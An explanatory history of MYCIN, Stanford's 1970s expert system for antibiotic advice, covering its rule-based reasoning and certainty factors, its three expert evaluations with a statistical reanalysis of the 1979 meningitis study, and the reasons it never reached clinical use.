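# MYCIN: how it was tested against infectious disease experts, and why it was never used in clinics

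## What MYCIN did, and the first two tests with unblinded experts

MYCIN was a computer program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with severe infections. Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on it in 1972. It was an early expert system, meaning a program that applies specialists' knowledge to give advice in a narrow field.

In a study published in 1979, infectious disease specialists from other institutions judged treatment plans without knowing who had written them, and they rated MYCIN's at least as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists. Yet doctors never used the program in routine care. Its builders had intended from the start to test it on hospital wards, but they never did, as they acknowledge in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book about the project. They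 retired the program's medical knowledge in 1978, a year before the study was published.

### Prescribing before the laboratory reports

When a doctor suspects bacteremia (bacteria in the blood, the first kind of infection MYCIN handled), a laboratory tries to grow the organism from a blood sample. Identifying it usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and testing which drugs work against it also takes a day or two. A very sick patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to rely on the patient's history and early clues, such as the organism's shape, how it takes up a stain and whether it grows without oxygen. The doctor then picks drugs that would work against each organism that could plausibly be the cause, which doctors call "covering" for those organisms. The drugs also have to suit the patient's allergies, age and kidneys. Treatment may even be unnecessary, because harmless bacteria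 that live on the body can contaminate a sample.

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the same book, cites studies that found doctors of the time often prescribed badly. Peterson and colleagues found in 1956 that 67% of 87 general practitioners gave antibiotics to every patient with an upper respiratory infection, without trying to distinguish viral from bacterial cases. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration certified enough of the common antibiotics to treat two illnesses in every person in the country. Kunin reported an estimate in 1973 that the average person needs such treatment at most once every five to ten years.

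The most detailed evidence came from Roberts and Visconti, who in 1972 reported on 1,035 consecutive admissions to a 500-bed community hospital. Of these patients, 340 received antibiotics or similar drugs, but only 35% of the 340 received them to treat an infection. Most of the others received them to prevent one. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of the treatments rational, 66% irrational and the rest questionable.

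The 66% figure overstates the problem that MYCIN could solve. Half of the irrationally treated patients did not need the drugs at all, and a doctor who prescribes out of habit is unlikely to consult a computer first. Still, of the 112 patients who did need treatment, 70 (62.5%) received a drug that was wrong for their condition, which was the error the builders had in mind. Those 70 were about one in five of everyone on these drugs in that hospital.

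Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, was already working on a system that warned of dangerous drug interactions, and he and his colleagues first considered a similar program to monitor antibiotic prescriptions. It would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers, as well as a specialist's knowledge of antibiotics to recognize a bad choice. A program with that much knowledge could also advise doctors directly, using facts they typed in, and so stand in for a specialist when none was available. Shortliffe, then a medical student, built the first version using medical knowledge from Cohen and the infectious disease physician Stanton Axline. Axline also suggested the name MYCIN, from the "-mycin" ending of many antibiotic names.

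### How a consultation worked

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of rules, if-then statements that link findings about a patient to a conclusion. Here is one, put into slightly plainer English:

> If the organism is gram-positive (it holds a particular stain), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The first version had 200 rules. The mature program had about 450, along with about 1,000 facts in tables, such as the shape and staining of each kind of bacterium. It listed 120 organisms, but its rules tied evidence directly to only 25 of them.

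The program used backward chaining, which means it started from a goal and worked backward to the findings it needed, rather than following a fixed questionnaire. Shortliffe traces the first steps in *Details of the Consultation System*. The top rule covered the whole task: if an organism required treatment, the program listed the drugs that might work and chose the best. To test the "if" part, it looked up the rules for deciding whether an organism required treatment. One of these depended on whether the organism was causing significant disease, which was likely under another rule if the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body. The program had no rule for determining where a sample had come from, so it printed a question for the doctor.

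MYCIN requested laboratory results from the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know the answer. For clinical judgments, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried its rules first. It also skipped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant.

The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to +1 for how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. A value of +1 means the conclusion is definitely true, -1 that it is definitely false, and 0 that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances out. Doctors could also attach certainty factors to their own answers. When a rule had several conditions, the program took the lowest certainty among them and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If the three findings in the rule above have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the rule supports streptococcus with a certainty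 of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Several rules often supported the same conclusion. The program combined two positive certainty factors, X and Y, as X + Y(1 − X), so factors of 0.4 and 0.5 gave 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This can be read as the first piece of evidence leaving 0.6 of the doubt and the second removing half of that. The order of the factors doesn't change the total, which can never exceed 1.

It is tempting to read 0.7 as a 70% chance, but that would be a mistake. If certainty factors had been purely a matter of probability, a rule's factor would have been roughly

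(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it. Evidence that raised a diagnosis from 20% to 60% would score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. In practice the specialists' numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated. The builders later conceded that their attempt to justify the scheme from probability theory was flawed. It had a practical weakness as well: two rules that rested on overlapping evidence could count it twice, and the people writing the rules had to correct for this by hand.

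These flaws seem to have done little harm to the advice. The builders report in *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, that MYCIN's decisions barely changed when Clancey and Cooper, two members of the group, widely varied the spacing of the certainty factors. The medical content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers. That makes sense, because MYCIN only had to separate the serious candidates from the rest to decide which organisms to cover.

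Last, the program chose drugs. For each organism on its list, it looked up how often samples of that organism at Stanford Hospital had responded to each drug (96% for gentamicin against *Pseudomonas*, for instance). If the laboratory had already tested the patient's own organism, those results replaced the general figures. The program then ruled out drugs that were unsafe for the patient and looked for the smallest combination that covered every organism on the list.

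The builders' *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reprints a session from June 1978 that shows all this on a real case, although MYCIN played no part in the patient's treatment. The patient was a 34-year-old man with meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and the laboratory had seen no organism in his spinal fluid. Question 35 of 43 was whether he had caught the infection in the hospital, and the user typed "WHY" in reply. The program displayed the rule it was trying to apply, under which a yes would point toward *E. coli* and three other bacteria. It ended with four organisms to cover, all inferred from clinical evidence alone, and recommended ampicillin and gentamicin in doses based on the man's weight of 70 kilograms. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it recommended penicillin with gentamicin instead.

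### The first bacteremia evaluation

By 1973 the group had run perhaps a hundred bacteremia cases through MYCIN, fixing the rules whenever something went wrong. Cohen and Axline were increasingly impressed, but they had helped write the rules. The group did not want to rely on anecdotes, so Shortliffe ran a formal test on randomly selected patients and reported it in his 1974 dissertation.

He first had to decide what would count as a right answer. The builders chose expert opinion, so MYCIN was right if specialists agreed with it, even if all of them turned out to be wrong. They had good reasons not to judge it by the organism that the laboratory eventually grew or by whether the patient recovered. A program can sensibly cover the four most likely organisms, and the culture can then grow a fifth that no specialist would have expected. Patients can also die despite the best treatment or recover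 despite the wrong one. But a test based on expert opinion can't show whether patients would have done better on MYCIN's advice.

Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed 15 cases. Each ran the first case through the program himself, then read printouts of the questions, answers and advice for the other 14. They judged MYCIN's overall performance and whether it had been right to treat, had picked out and identified the organisms that mattered, and had recommended drugs that would cover them. The approval rating was just under 75%.

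The builders found a score near 75% encouraging but too low for a program meant to be an expert. Before releasing MYCIN for clinical use, they had wanted a majority of specialists to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases. With a sample of only 15 cases, that target required 14 and the score meant about 11, a difference of about three patients.

The evaluators also complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a list of typed questions and answers, and they wondered how the program could. Some objected to how long the work took. They also seemed to hold the computer to a different, perhaps stricter, standard than a human consultant. Outside critics pointed out that the evaluators worked where MYCIN had been developed, and that prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region. MYCIN's drug tables came from Stanford's own laboratory, so Stanford doctors may have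 been more likely than others to agree with its advice.

### The second bacteremia evaluation

The group tried to fix these problems in a second test in the mid-1970s, which Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979. Ten specialists took part, five from Stanford and five from other centers. Instead of printouts, they received copies of 15 patients' charts up to the point when treatment had to be chosen, which gave them much more information than the first panel had. They also received a small fee and checklists to speed up the work. Some still took more than 12 months to return their forms.

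The builders had refined the bacteremia rules considerably since the first test. Overall approval was again about 75%.

The score didn't improve, perhaps because the outside specialists were harder to please and this canceled out any gain from the better rules. The results can't show whether this happened, because the rules, the evaluators and the material they read had all changed since the first test.

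The evaluators also still knew they were judging a computer, and some of their objections would have applied to any advice it gave. One wrote that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and that a doctor would have to see the patient to judge. That may well be true, but the evaluator was working from a chart and had not seen the patient either.

The more serious gap was that no human specialist had submitted treatment plans to the same panel, so nobody knew what a good score was. If specialists would approve of each other's advice 95% of the time, 75% was a clear failure. But MYCIN was already as good as the specialists if they disagreed among themselves about a quarter of the time, and in that case nobody could reach the 90% target. The builders began to suspect that 75% might be close to the highest score anyone could get. To find out, they needed to mix MYCIN's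 plans with plans written by people and not tell the evaluators which were which.

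## The blinded meningitis study of 1979 and what its numbers can bear

By the time of the third test, the group had extended MYCIN's rules from bacteremia to meningitis. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's treatment plans for ten meningitis patients with plans from nine human sources. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the study that September.

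### How the study worked

A physician who knew neither MYCIN's methods nor its rules about meningitis picked ten patients from old charts at a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases had to be hard to diagnose and varied, with at most three viral cases and at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. In six of the ten, a stained sample of spinal fluid showed no organism, so anyone choosing drugs had to rely on the clinical picture.

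Each case had a detailed summary that ended just before treatment began. The researchers ran MYCIN, unchanged, on these summaries alone. They gave the same summaries to eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project: five infectious disease faculty members, a senior fellow in the field, a senior resident and a senior medical student. All eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The tenth plan for each case was the treatment the patient's own doctors had given. The researchers called these ten sources "prescribers".

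The evaluators were eight specialists from other institutions who had published clinical reports on managing meningitis. For each case they received the summary and the ten plans, which were in random order and a standard format. They did not know who the prescribers were or that one was a computer. Each plan was a short list of drugs and doses, so its wording could hardly reveal whether it came from MYCIN.

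Each evaluator first wrote down their own treatment, then marked each of the ten plans as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Yu and colleagues counted the first two marks as "acceptable". Eight evaluators rated ten plans for each of ten cases, for a total of 800 ratings.

### The results

The table gives the scores that Yu and colleagues published. A majority means at least five of the eight evaluators. The last column counts the cases where drugs could have treated the infection, but the plan would not have worked against the organism that turned out to cause it.

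| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
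| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest share of acceptable ratings, while the five faculty members averaged 55.5%, and no faculty member won majority approval in more than 50% of cases. These results largely answer a question the bacteremia tests had left open, whether 75% approval was a good score. The meningitis cases were unusually hard, and Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine ones, but the builders' 90% target now looked like one that few specialists could reach.

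The majority column also shows that the patients' own doctors did as well as MYCIN, with seven cases out of ten. They did so by prescribing broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. According to Yu and colleagues, MYCIN and the faculty were more selective. Needless antibiotics were a large part of the problem that prompted the project, so a high score on this measure does not always indicate good prescribing.

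MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin alone:

- **Meningococcal meningitis.** Four evaluators also chose penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rejected MYCIN's plan. A four-four tie counted as a failure.
- **Group B *Streptococcus*.** Most evaluators preferred to start with ampicillin and gentamicin.
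- ***Listeria*.** Most evaluators used two drugs.

Penicillin would have worked against the actual organism each time. The disagreement was about how wide a range of organisms to treat for before anyone knew which one it was.

MYCIN's clean record in the last column rests on very few patients. Five of the seven misses involved a single case of tuberculous meningitis, and the other two involved a meningococcal case and a fungal case. The student missed a pathogen in three different cases, which must have been these three. The other four misses, one each by Faculty 1, Faculty 2, the fellow and the resident, were therefore all in the tuberculosis case. On this measure, MYCIN differs from the two best-rated faculty members by one patient.

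Headache and other neurological symptoms had lasted for a week before admission, which was an important clue to tuberculosis. A tired or hurried doctor can overlook such a detail, but a program with a rule about it checks every time. Yu and colleagues thought this thoroughness helped explain MYCIN's performance, as did its detailed and current knowledge. In one case the best treatment, a low dose of amphotericin B combined with flucytosine, had been described only in recent issues of specialist journals.

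### Did MYCIN beat the faculty?

MYCIN's lead over the best-rated faculty member was 52 acceptable ratings to 50, or 2.5 percentage points. If all the ratings were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 80 + 0.625 × 0.375 / 80) ≈ 0.076

or about 7.6 points. The lead is a third of one standard error, so it is no evidence that MYCIN was better. Its 9.5-point lead over the faculty average is more substantial, but the same method gives a standard error of about 5.9 points. That puts the plausible range at roughly 2 points behind the faculty to 21 points ahead.

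The true uncertainty is probably larger. Each prescriber's 80 ratings come from eight evaluators judging the same ten plans, so one unpopular plan can lower the prescriber's score by up to ten percentage points. Using the same cases for every prescriber helps, since a case that divided the evaluators was likely to lower everyone's score. Still, Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. Adding more would have been hard, because each evaluator already had 100 plans to judge.

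Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers. They used an F test, which compares the spread between prescribers' average scores with the spread among the evaluators' scores for the same prescriber, and obtained F = 3.29, with p < 0.01. If all ten prescribers had been equally good, differences this large would have arisen by chance less than one time in a hundred. So the prescribers were not all equally good, but the F test can't show which of them differed.

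To find that out, Yu and colleagues used Tukey's test, which compares prescribers in pairs and allows for the large number of pairs. The following estimate of the gap this test required is a rough calculation from the published figures and is not in the paper. Each evaluator in effect gave each prescriber a mark out of ten. The F value implies that evaluators' marks for the same prescriber had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the average of eight marks had a standard error of about 0.6. With ten prescribers, Tukey's test requires a gap of about 4.6 standard errors, which is about 2.8 marks out of ten, or 28 percentage points.

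Only the student trailed anyone by 30 points or more, falling at least that far behind MYCIN, Faculty 1, Faculty 2 and the fellow. MYCIN was only 22.5 points ahead of the lowest-rated faculty member. Without the student, the F statistic falls to about 1.6, which could well be due to chance. The significant result therefore mostly shows that a medical student did worse than specialists and MYCIN.

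*Major Lessons from This Work*, written by MYCIN's builders, concludes that the outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than they disagreed with Stanford's experts. The numbers support this careful conclusion. They also make it unlikely that MYCIN was much worse than the faculty on cases like these, but they are too few to show that it was better.

### How much the specialists disagreed

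The journal's editors had made the group shorten its analysis. Later in 1979, Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, checked how reliable the 800 ratings were, and MYCIN's builders published his findings in *The Problem of Evaluation*.

He first looked for ratings that contradicted each other. In 15 instances an evaluator had rejected a plan identical to their own. In another 22, an evaluator had given different marks to identical plans from different prescribers. These 37 ratings were only 4.6% of the total. Many may have arisen because the forms listed doses as well as drugs, and some evaluators seem to have judged the doses despite instructions to ignore them.

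Disagreement between evaluators was a much bigger problem. Letsinger counted a plan as generally acceptable if at least six of the eight evaluators accepted it, and generally unacceptable if no more than two did. Of the 100 plans, 53 fell in between. He found that pairs of evaluators agreed on whether a plan was acceptable only 59.1% of the time.

That is not far above what guessing would produce. The evaluators accepted 53.5% of all plans. Two people who accepted plans at random at that rate would agree about 0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 50% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the evaluators scored about

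(0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

This is a rough estimate and not one of Letsinger's figures, but it is low by any standard.

He looked for a pattern that might explain the disagreement, and concluded that the specialists had different views about how to treat these patients. A few odd cases or prescribers did not account for it. Some evaluators were more lenient than others, but this explained almost none of the disagreement. There were hints of two schools of thought, with three evaluators in one and two in the other, but these were too weak to matter much.

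The evaluators disagreed so much that no prescriber could have satisfied them all, which makes MYCIN's 65% a good score. Their disagreement also made the study a poor measure of differences in skill. If the evaluators had agreed no more often than chance, every prescriber would have ended up near 40 acceptable ratings out of 80, however good or bad their plans were. Seven of the ten prescribers scored between 55% and 65%, and some of that closeness may come from noise in the ratings rather than equal skill.

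Letsinger also scored the evaluators themselves. In 71 of 80 instances, the treatment an evaluator had written down matched one of the ten plans, so the other seven evaluators had already rated it. By those ratings, the evaluators averaged 69.9%, and four of the eight scored higher than any prescriber, including MYCIN. If the comparison is fair, MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists but somewhat worse than the average specialist on the national panel.

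The comparison between the evaluators and the Stanford doctors may not be fair. The evaluators were supposed to write down their own treatment before turning the page to see the ten plans, but nothing stopped them from looking first. MYCIN's builders suspected that seeing the plans had reminded some evaluators of treatments, a benefit the Stanford doctors never had. The calculation also left out the nine treatments that matched nobody else's, which would probably have scored badly because they were unusual. Three of the five Stanford faculty members would have qualified for the national panel, which is another reason to doubt that the gap in skill was large.

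### Some figures to correct

Several numbers and descriptions in accounts of this study are wrong, including some by the builders.

*Major Lessons from This Work* wrongly describes the ten cases as randomly selected. The physician chose them to be difficult and varied. Yu and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that a random sample might have contained too narrow a range of meningitis to test anyone properly. We therefore can't tell from the scores how often MYCIN would have been right on the patients a hospital ordinarily sees.

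MYCIN scored 65% in this study, though popular accounts often give the figure as 69%. The error may have come from the nearest published figure, the 69.9% that the evaluators scored against each other, but this is a guess.

*The Problem of Evaluation* gives the average score of the ten prescribers as 0.585. The published ratings total 428 out of 800, or 0.535, so 0.585 is probably a misprint. The same chapter puts the best faculty ratings at 70–80%, but the highest faculty rating in the published table is 62.5%. The lower figures make the case for MYCIN look stronger because they widen its lead over the faculty.

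### What the study left out

Like the bacteremia tests, the study could not show whether MYCIN's advice would have helped patients. Yu and colleagues wrote that the program's effect on patients, its cost, its legal implications and its acceptability to doctors remained open questions.

No practicing doctor used MYCIN in the study. The researchers gave it carefully prepared summaries, whereas a doctor on a ward might misread a question, leave out a finding or type something wrong. The ten cases also did not test whether MYCIN could recognize a patient outside its competence, because all ten patients had infectious meningitis.

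The computer scientist John McCarthy, also at Stanford, told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, and the program accepted this. MYCIN's builders, who recount the episode in a footnote, called his test malicious. It showed that the program could have a patient's sex on record and still fail to reject an impossible answer. The error itself matters little, because a doctor would be unlikely to enter that answer.

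McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gave a more worrying example. When the user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhea the patient would most likely die first. McCarthy accepted that MYCIN performed on a par with specialists when doctors used it as intended, and he expected a physician to know that the diarrhea needed treating. But some experts he spoke to thought the program was nowhere near ready for practical use because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

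Researchers now run similar comparisons with language models. In *Evaluating GPT-4o in infectious disease diagnostics and management*, Zhan, Dang and colleagues (2025) put 75 questions to GPT-4o, three residents and three senior infectious disease specialists, and blinded experts rated the answers. The model nearly matched the specialists on true-or-false questions (87.5% against 90.3%) but was less accurate than they were on open-ended questions and clinical cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Infectious Disease Decision-Making*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four models, including ChatGPT-5, with residents rather than specialists on ten real cases. Doctors who used a model gave more complete answers than doctors or models alone. Stronger models have come out since both studies. Blinding is also harder now than it was with MYCIN, whose bare lists of drugs largely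 concealed their source. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of drug advice from physicians and ChatGPT, all three evaluators could reliably tell which answers came from the chatbot.

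## The builders' account: workflow, computers, money and staff

The Stanford group had already stopped developing MYCIN when the meningitis study appeared in September 1979. They had largely stopped adding medical knowledge by 1977, and in late 1978 they froze the program, keeping it only for demonstrations and student projects on SUMEX, the shared research computer it ran on.

The people who made these decisions gave the fullest explanation about six years later, in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* and *Major Lessons from This Work*, two chapters of their 1984 book. They knew the facts at first hand and were frank about their own waning interest. But by 1984 they were working on a successor, ONCOCIN, which they had designed around the lessons they drew from MYCIN. That gave them some reason to stress the faults ONCOCIN was meant to fix. They also predicted that doctors would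 reject MYCIN on the wards, but never ran a trial to test this.

The two chapters explain two separate decisions. A shortage of money and medical staff largely explains why the group stopped extending MYCIN's knowledge. But according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, those problems need not have prevented a ward trial, because the program worked and a trial would have taken relatively little extra effort. The builders say they decided against a trial because they expected doctors to find MYCIN too inconvenient.

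### What a consultation would have involved

A doctor considering an antibiotic would first have had to find a free terminal and log on. MYCIN then usually asked 50 or 60 questions, and the doctor had to type the answers. Many were about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, so the doctor would have been copying them from one machine to another.

When many people were using SUMEX, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. For 55 questions, that is about half a minute to a minute each. The doctor could instead have phoned a specialist to discuss the case.

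The builders had tried to make the typing easier. MYCIN corrected obvious spelling mistakes and accepted the first few letters of an answer if they matched only one possible answer. But doctors couldn't volunteer information, so a doctor who knew the crucial fact about a patient had to wait for the program to prompt for it.

This was a side effect of backward chaining. The builders had chosen that method largely because it let the program ask specific questions that doctors could answer in one or two words. Letting doctors describe the patient in their own words would have required the program to understand ordinary English, which the group thought too hard to attempt. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, built an addition called BAOBAB that accepted an opening description of the patient, but it never worked well enough for the group to include it in MYCIN.

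Connecting SUMEX to the laboratory computers would have removed many of the questions. The group considered this but lacked the resources, and doubted that a research machine could ever serve doctors reliably. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that the effort and expense weren't justified while MYCIN was only a research program. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the missing connection was one of the things that kept MYCIN a research program.

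The builders also couldn't easily give MYCIN a computer of its own. It was written in Interlisp, a version of the programming language Lisp, and a program of its size needed a more powerful machine than hospital wards and doctors' offices had. Rewriting it in another language would have let it run on smaller machines. But part of DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program for working out the structure of molecules, had just been rewritten this way, and the group knew it had taken a great deal of work from someone who knew the code intimately. The same effort would have made sense for MYCIN only if the builders had been convinced that doctors would use the result widely, and they weren't.

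### Why few doctors would have gone to the trouble

Doctors might have put up with some of this for a program they badly wanted. The builders had evidence that many doctors prescribed antibiotics poorly, but they came to see that this didn't mean doctors felt a need for help. Most seemed satisfied with how they chose the drugs. Doctors at a teaching hospital such as Stanford may also have needed less help than others. The builders were designing a program mainly for doctors outside universities, whom they didn't meet in their daily work.

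MYCIN also covered too little. In 1984, its builders said it wasn't used routinely partly because it wasn't cost-effective for problems as narrow as bacteremia and meningitis. Adding more infections would have made it useful to more doctors. But the number of questions rose as the program's knowledge grew, so MYCIN would also have become slower to use unless the group found another way to enter the data.

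In the same answer, the builders say that computers able to run Interlisp were still too expensive. Elsewhere in the chapter, they say that smaller, cheaper machines had made it much more feasible to move such programs out of the laboratory. Both statements can be true, because a machine could be cheap by the standards of 1978 and still cost too much for a program that a doctor would rarely need.

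The group at first believed in what they called the "better mousetrap" theory, that if they built a program that solved an important problem well, other people would get it into use. They later called this naive. They had also thought that documenting the prescribing errors was the right place to start.

### Money, staff and new drugs

The US National Institutes of Health supported MYCIN for its first three years. The group then struggled to find an agency that would pay for both medical and AI research, so they submitted separate proposals for the two. Only the AI proposals succeeded, winning money from the National Science Foundation and two military funders, the Office of Naval Research and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. This money paid for projects such as EMYCIN, which was MYCIN's reasoning machinery without the medical knowledge, and GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules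 to teach students.

According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the medical agencies wanted finished programs to send to hospitals, private practices, military bases or even space installations. They took the early bacteremia work as a sign that such programs were nearly ready and that the group only had to add other infections. They also seemed to think that someone could do this by copying sentences out of textbooks. This is how disappointed applicants remembered the agencies' reasoning, and the agencies may have had other objections. But it fits another of the builders' complaints, that they had trouble raising money to improve the program's medical knowledge once the program was large and competent.

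The group was also losing Axline and Yu, who had supplied much of its medical expertise. Both were leaving Stanford when the program still needed rules for other infections. The builders had tried to create tools to let specialists enter and correct rules without a programmer's help, but in a field this complicated they still needed people to turn a specialist's knowledge into rules. They also found that someone had to take charge of the whole collection to keep it consistent. Replacing Axline and Yu would have meant finding specialists willing to spend a lot of time on this work.

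The researchers themselves had lost enthusiasm for putting MYCIN into practice. They had found weaknesses in its design and preferred to work on them in new programs. From GUIDON, for example, they learned that rules good enough for giving advice were poor material for teaching, because the rules left out much of the reasoning students needed to understand them. As computer scientists, they found this problem more interesting than connecting MYCIN to a laboratory.

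In the five years after the group froze MYCIN, drug companies introduced the "third-generation" cephalosporins, antibiotics that worked against a wide range of bacteria and were less toxic than older drugs. These drugs changed how doctors treated several common infections, and MYCIN's advice quickly became outdated. This can't explain the decision of 1978, since most of the change came afterward. But by 1984 nobody could have started using the program without first updating it, and any hospital that adopted it would have needed a specialist to keep revising it.

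### ONCOCIN, the program that did reach a clinic

ONCOCIN is the closest thing to a test of the builders' explanation. The builders began designing it in July 1979 to advise doctors on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, known as protocols. They chose this field because it suited a computer program in ways that antibiotic treatment had not. Protocol documents already set out much of the necessary knowledge, and doctors already recorded each visit on a paper form called a flow sheet.

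The group studied how information moved through Stanford's oncology clinic before settling the design. They also showed mock-ups to people with little or no experience of computers and revised the design until everyone was satisfied. The finished screen looked like the flow sheet, and doctors needed only half an hour of training to use it. After examining a patient, the doctor filled in the screen on a small 21-key keypad, in any order, and could leave most items blank. One part of the program collected the entries while another worked out the treatment, so the advice was generally ready when the doctor finished. Filling in the screen took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced paperwork the doctor would otherwise have had to do.

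Even so, the first version annoyed doctors because it interrupted them for information that wasn't on the form and required them to justify tiny changes in dose, such as those that came from using a different size of pill. The group fixed both problems. Some doctors then asked whether the program could print a progress note, the written record of the visit, and the group added this too. It saved doctors the time of dictating the note and, by the builders' account, immediately made the program more attractive.

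Doctors did use ONCOCIN, starting in May 1981, when eight oncology fellows began using it three mornings a week for patients with lymphoma. SUMEX's 1985 annual report still describes its use as limited. By then it covered lymphoma clinics on three mornings a week and a breast cancer clinic on one day. It ran on a computer shared with other researchers, and the group held back from adding more kinds of cancer because they couldn't guarantee a reasonable response time, which had also been one of MYCIN's main problems.

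To solve it, the group rewrote the program for single-user workstations and put the new version into the clinic in mid-1986. According to the 1988 report of SUMEX-AIM, the national research project built around the shared computer, a very stable version became available early that year and more fellows were learning to use it. The group had also sent a copy to the University of Pittsburgh for evaluation. In 1984 they had expected to make ONCOCIN a full part of the clinic's routine within a few years, but in 1988 they were still working toward that. Much of their research had turned to general tools such as PROTEGE, which helped people build similar programs for other conditions, including high blood pressure.

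This history supports the builders' view that convenience mattered, but it is weak evidence that inconvenience kept MYCIN out of use, because the two programs differed in other ways too. ONCOCIN helped doctors apply written protocols at scheduled visits, whereas MYCIN had to work out what might be infecting a very sick patient. Oncologists had helped design ONCOCIN for their own clinic, and a project member was there to help whenever the program was running. Any of these differences could have made doctors more willing to use ONCOCIN. A better test would have been to try MYCIN on a ward with a faster computer and a link to the laboratory.

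The progress notes are stronger evidence, because the group changed one feature while the doctors and the clinic stayed the same. But the builders give no figures for use before and after the change.

### Was the rule-based method at fault?

Some critics saw a more basic problem than slow computers and typing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits asked why so few programs were advising doctors after decades of promises. They blamed the rule-based method itself and named MYCIN as an example of it.

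Their main objection was that rules look independent but affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Whoever writes a rule has to anticipate its effect on all the others, and new rules can interfere with old ones as a program grows. They also argued that rules record what experts do but not why. A program with no knowledge of causes can't reason as a specialist does in a difficult case, about how a disease causes its symptoms, how it changes over time and how a second disease might alter the clinical picture.

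Schwartz and colleagues went further, writing that these problems kept even relatively small rule-based programs from performing reliably enough. MYCIN's ratings in the meningitis study seem to contradict this, at least for the infections it covered. Their argument better explains why MYCIN would have been hard to expand. It needed to expand to be worth a doctor's time, and its builders had struggled to combine knowledge from different experts. But Schwartz and colleagues don't discuss terminals, typing or waiting, so their article is no evidence that those obstacles were unimportant.

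PUFF, a rule-based program that the Stanford group built with EMYCIN, shows that the method could be used in practice. It interpreted lung function tests and took its data directly from the medical instruments, so nobody had to type the results in. Schwartz and colleagues themselves listed interpreting lung tests among the few clinical tasks that such systems had managed to do. PUFF is consistent with both explanations, since its task was narrow and the program was convenient to use.

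### If computers were the problem, why did adoption stay slow?

Some 40 years after MYCIN, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner argued that the old technical obstacles were long gone, yet doctors still used almost none of its successors. Computers had become fast and cheap, and hospitals had begun to keep patients' records electronically. If typing and waiting had been the only obstacles, programs like MYCIN should have spread. He made this objection in his essay "The End of Human Doctors – Understanding Medicine", which the blog post *MYCIN was never used* quotes at length.

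He instead thought hospitals had little reason to reorganize their work around MYCIN because it automated a part of the job that took almost no time. A doctor seeing a patient with a cough may spend a long time asking questions, listening to the chest and waiting for tests, but then chooses an antibiotic in seconds.

This is a good argument against a program meant to save time, but the builders meant MYCIN to prevent bad choices. A doctor can choose in seconds and still choose wrongly, as the studies of prescribing had shown. Oakden-Rayner does explain persuasively why doctors didn't feel they needed help. A decision that takes a few seconds doesn't feel like a problem, so even a five-minute consultation is a nuisance. The builders made a very similar point when they said that most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics.

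His objection shows that poor technology alone did not keep MYCIN out of clinics, but the builders never claimed it did. Even with better computers, they would still have needed doctors who felt a need for advice, money to write rules about other infections, and specialists to keep the drug information current. If several of the builders' reasons were right, one would expect similar programs to fail to spread later, as they did.

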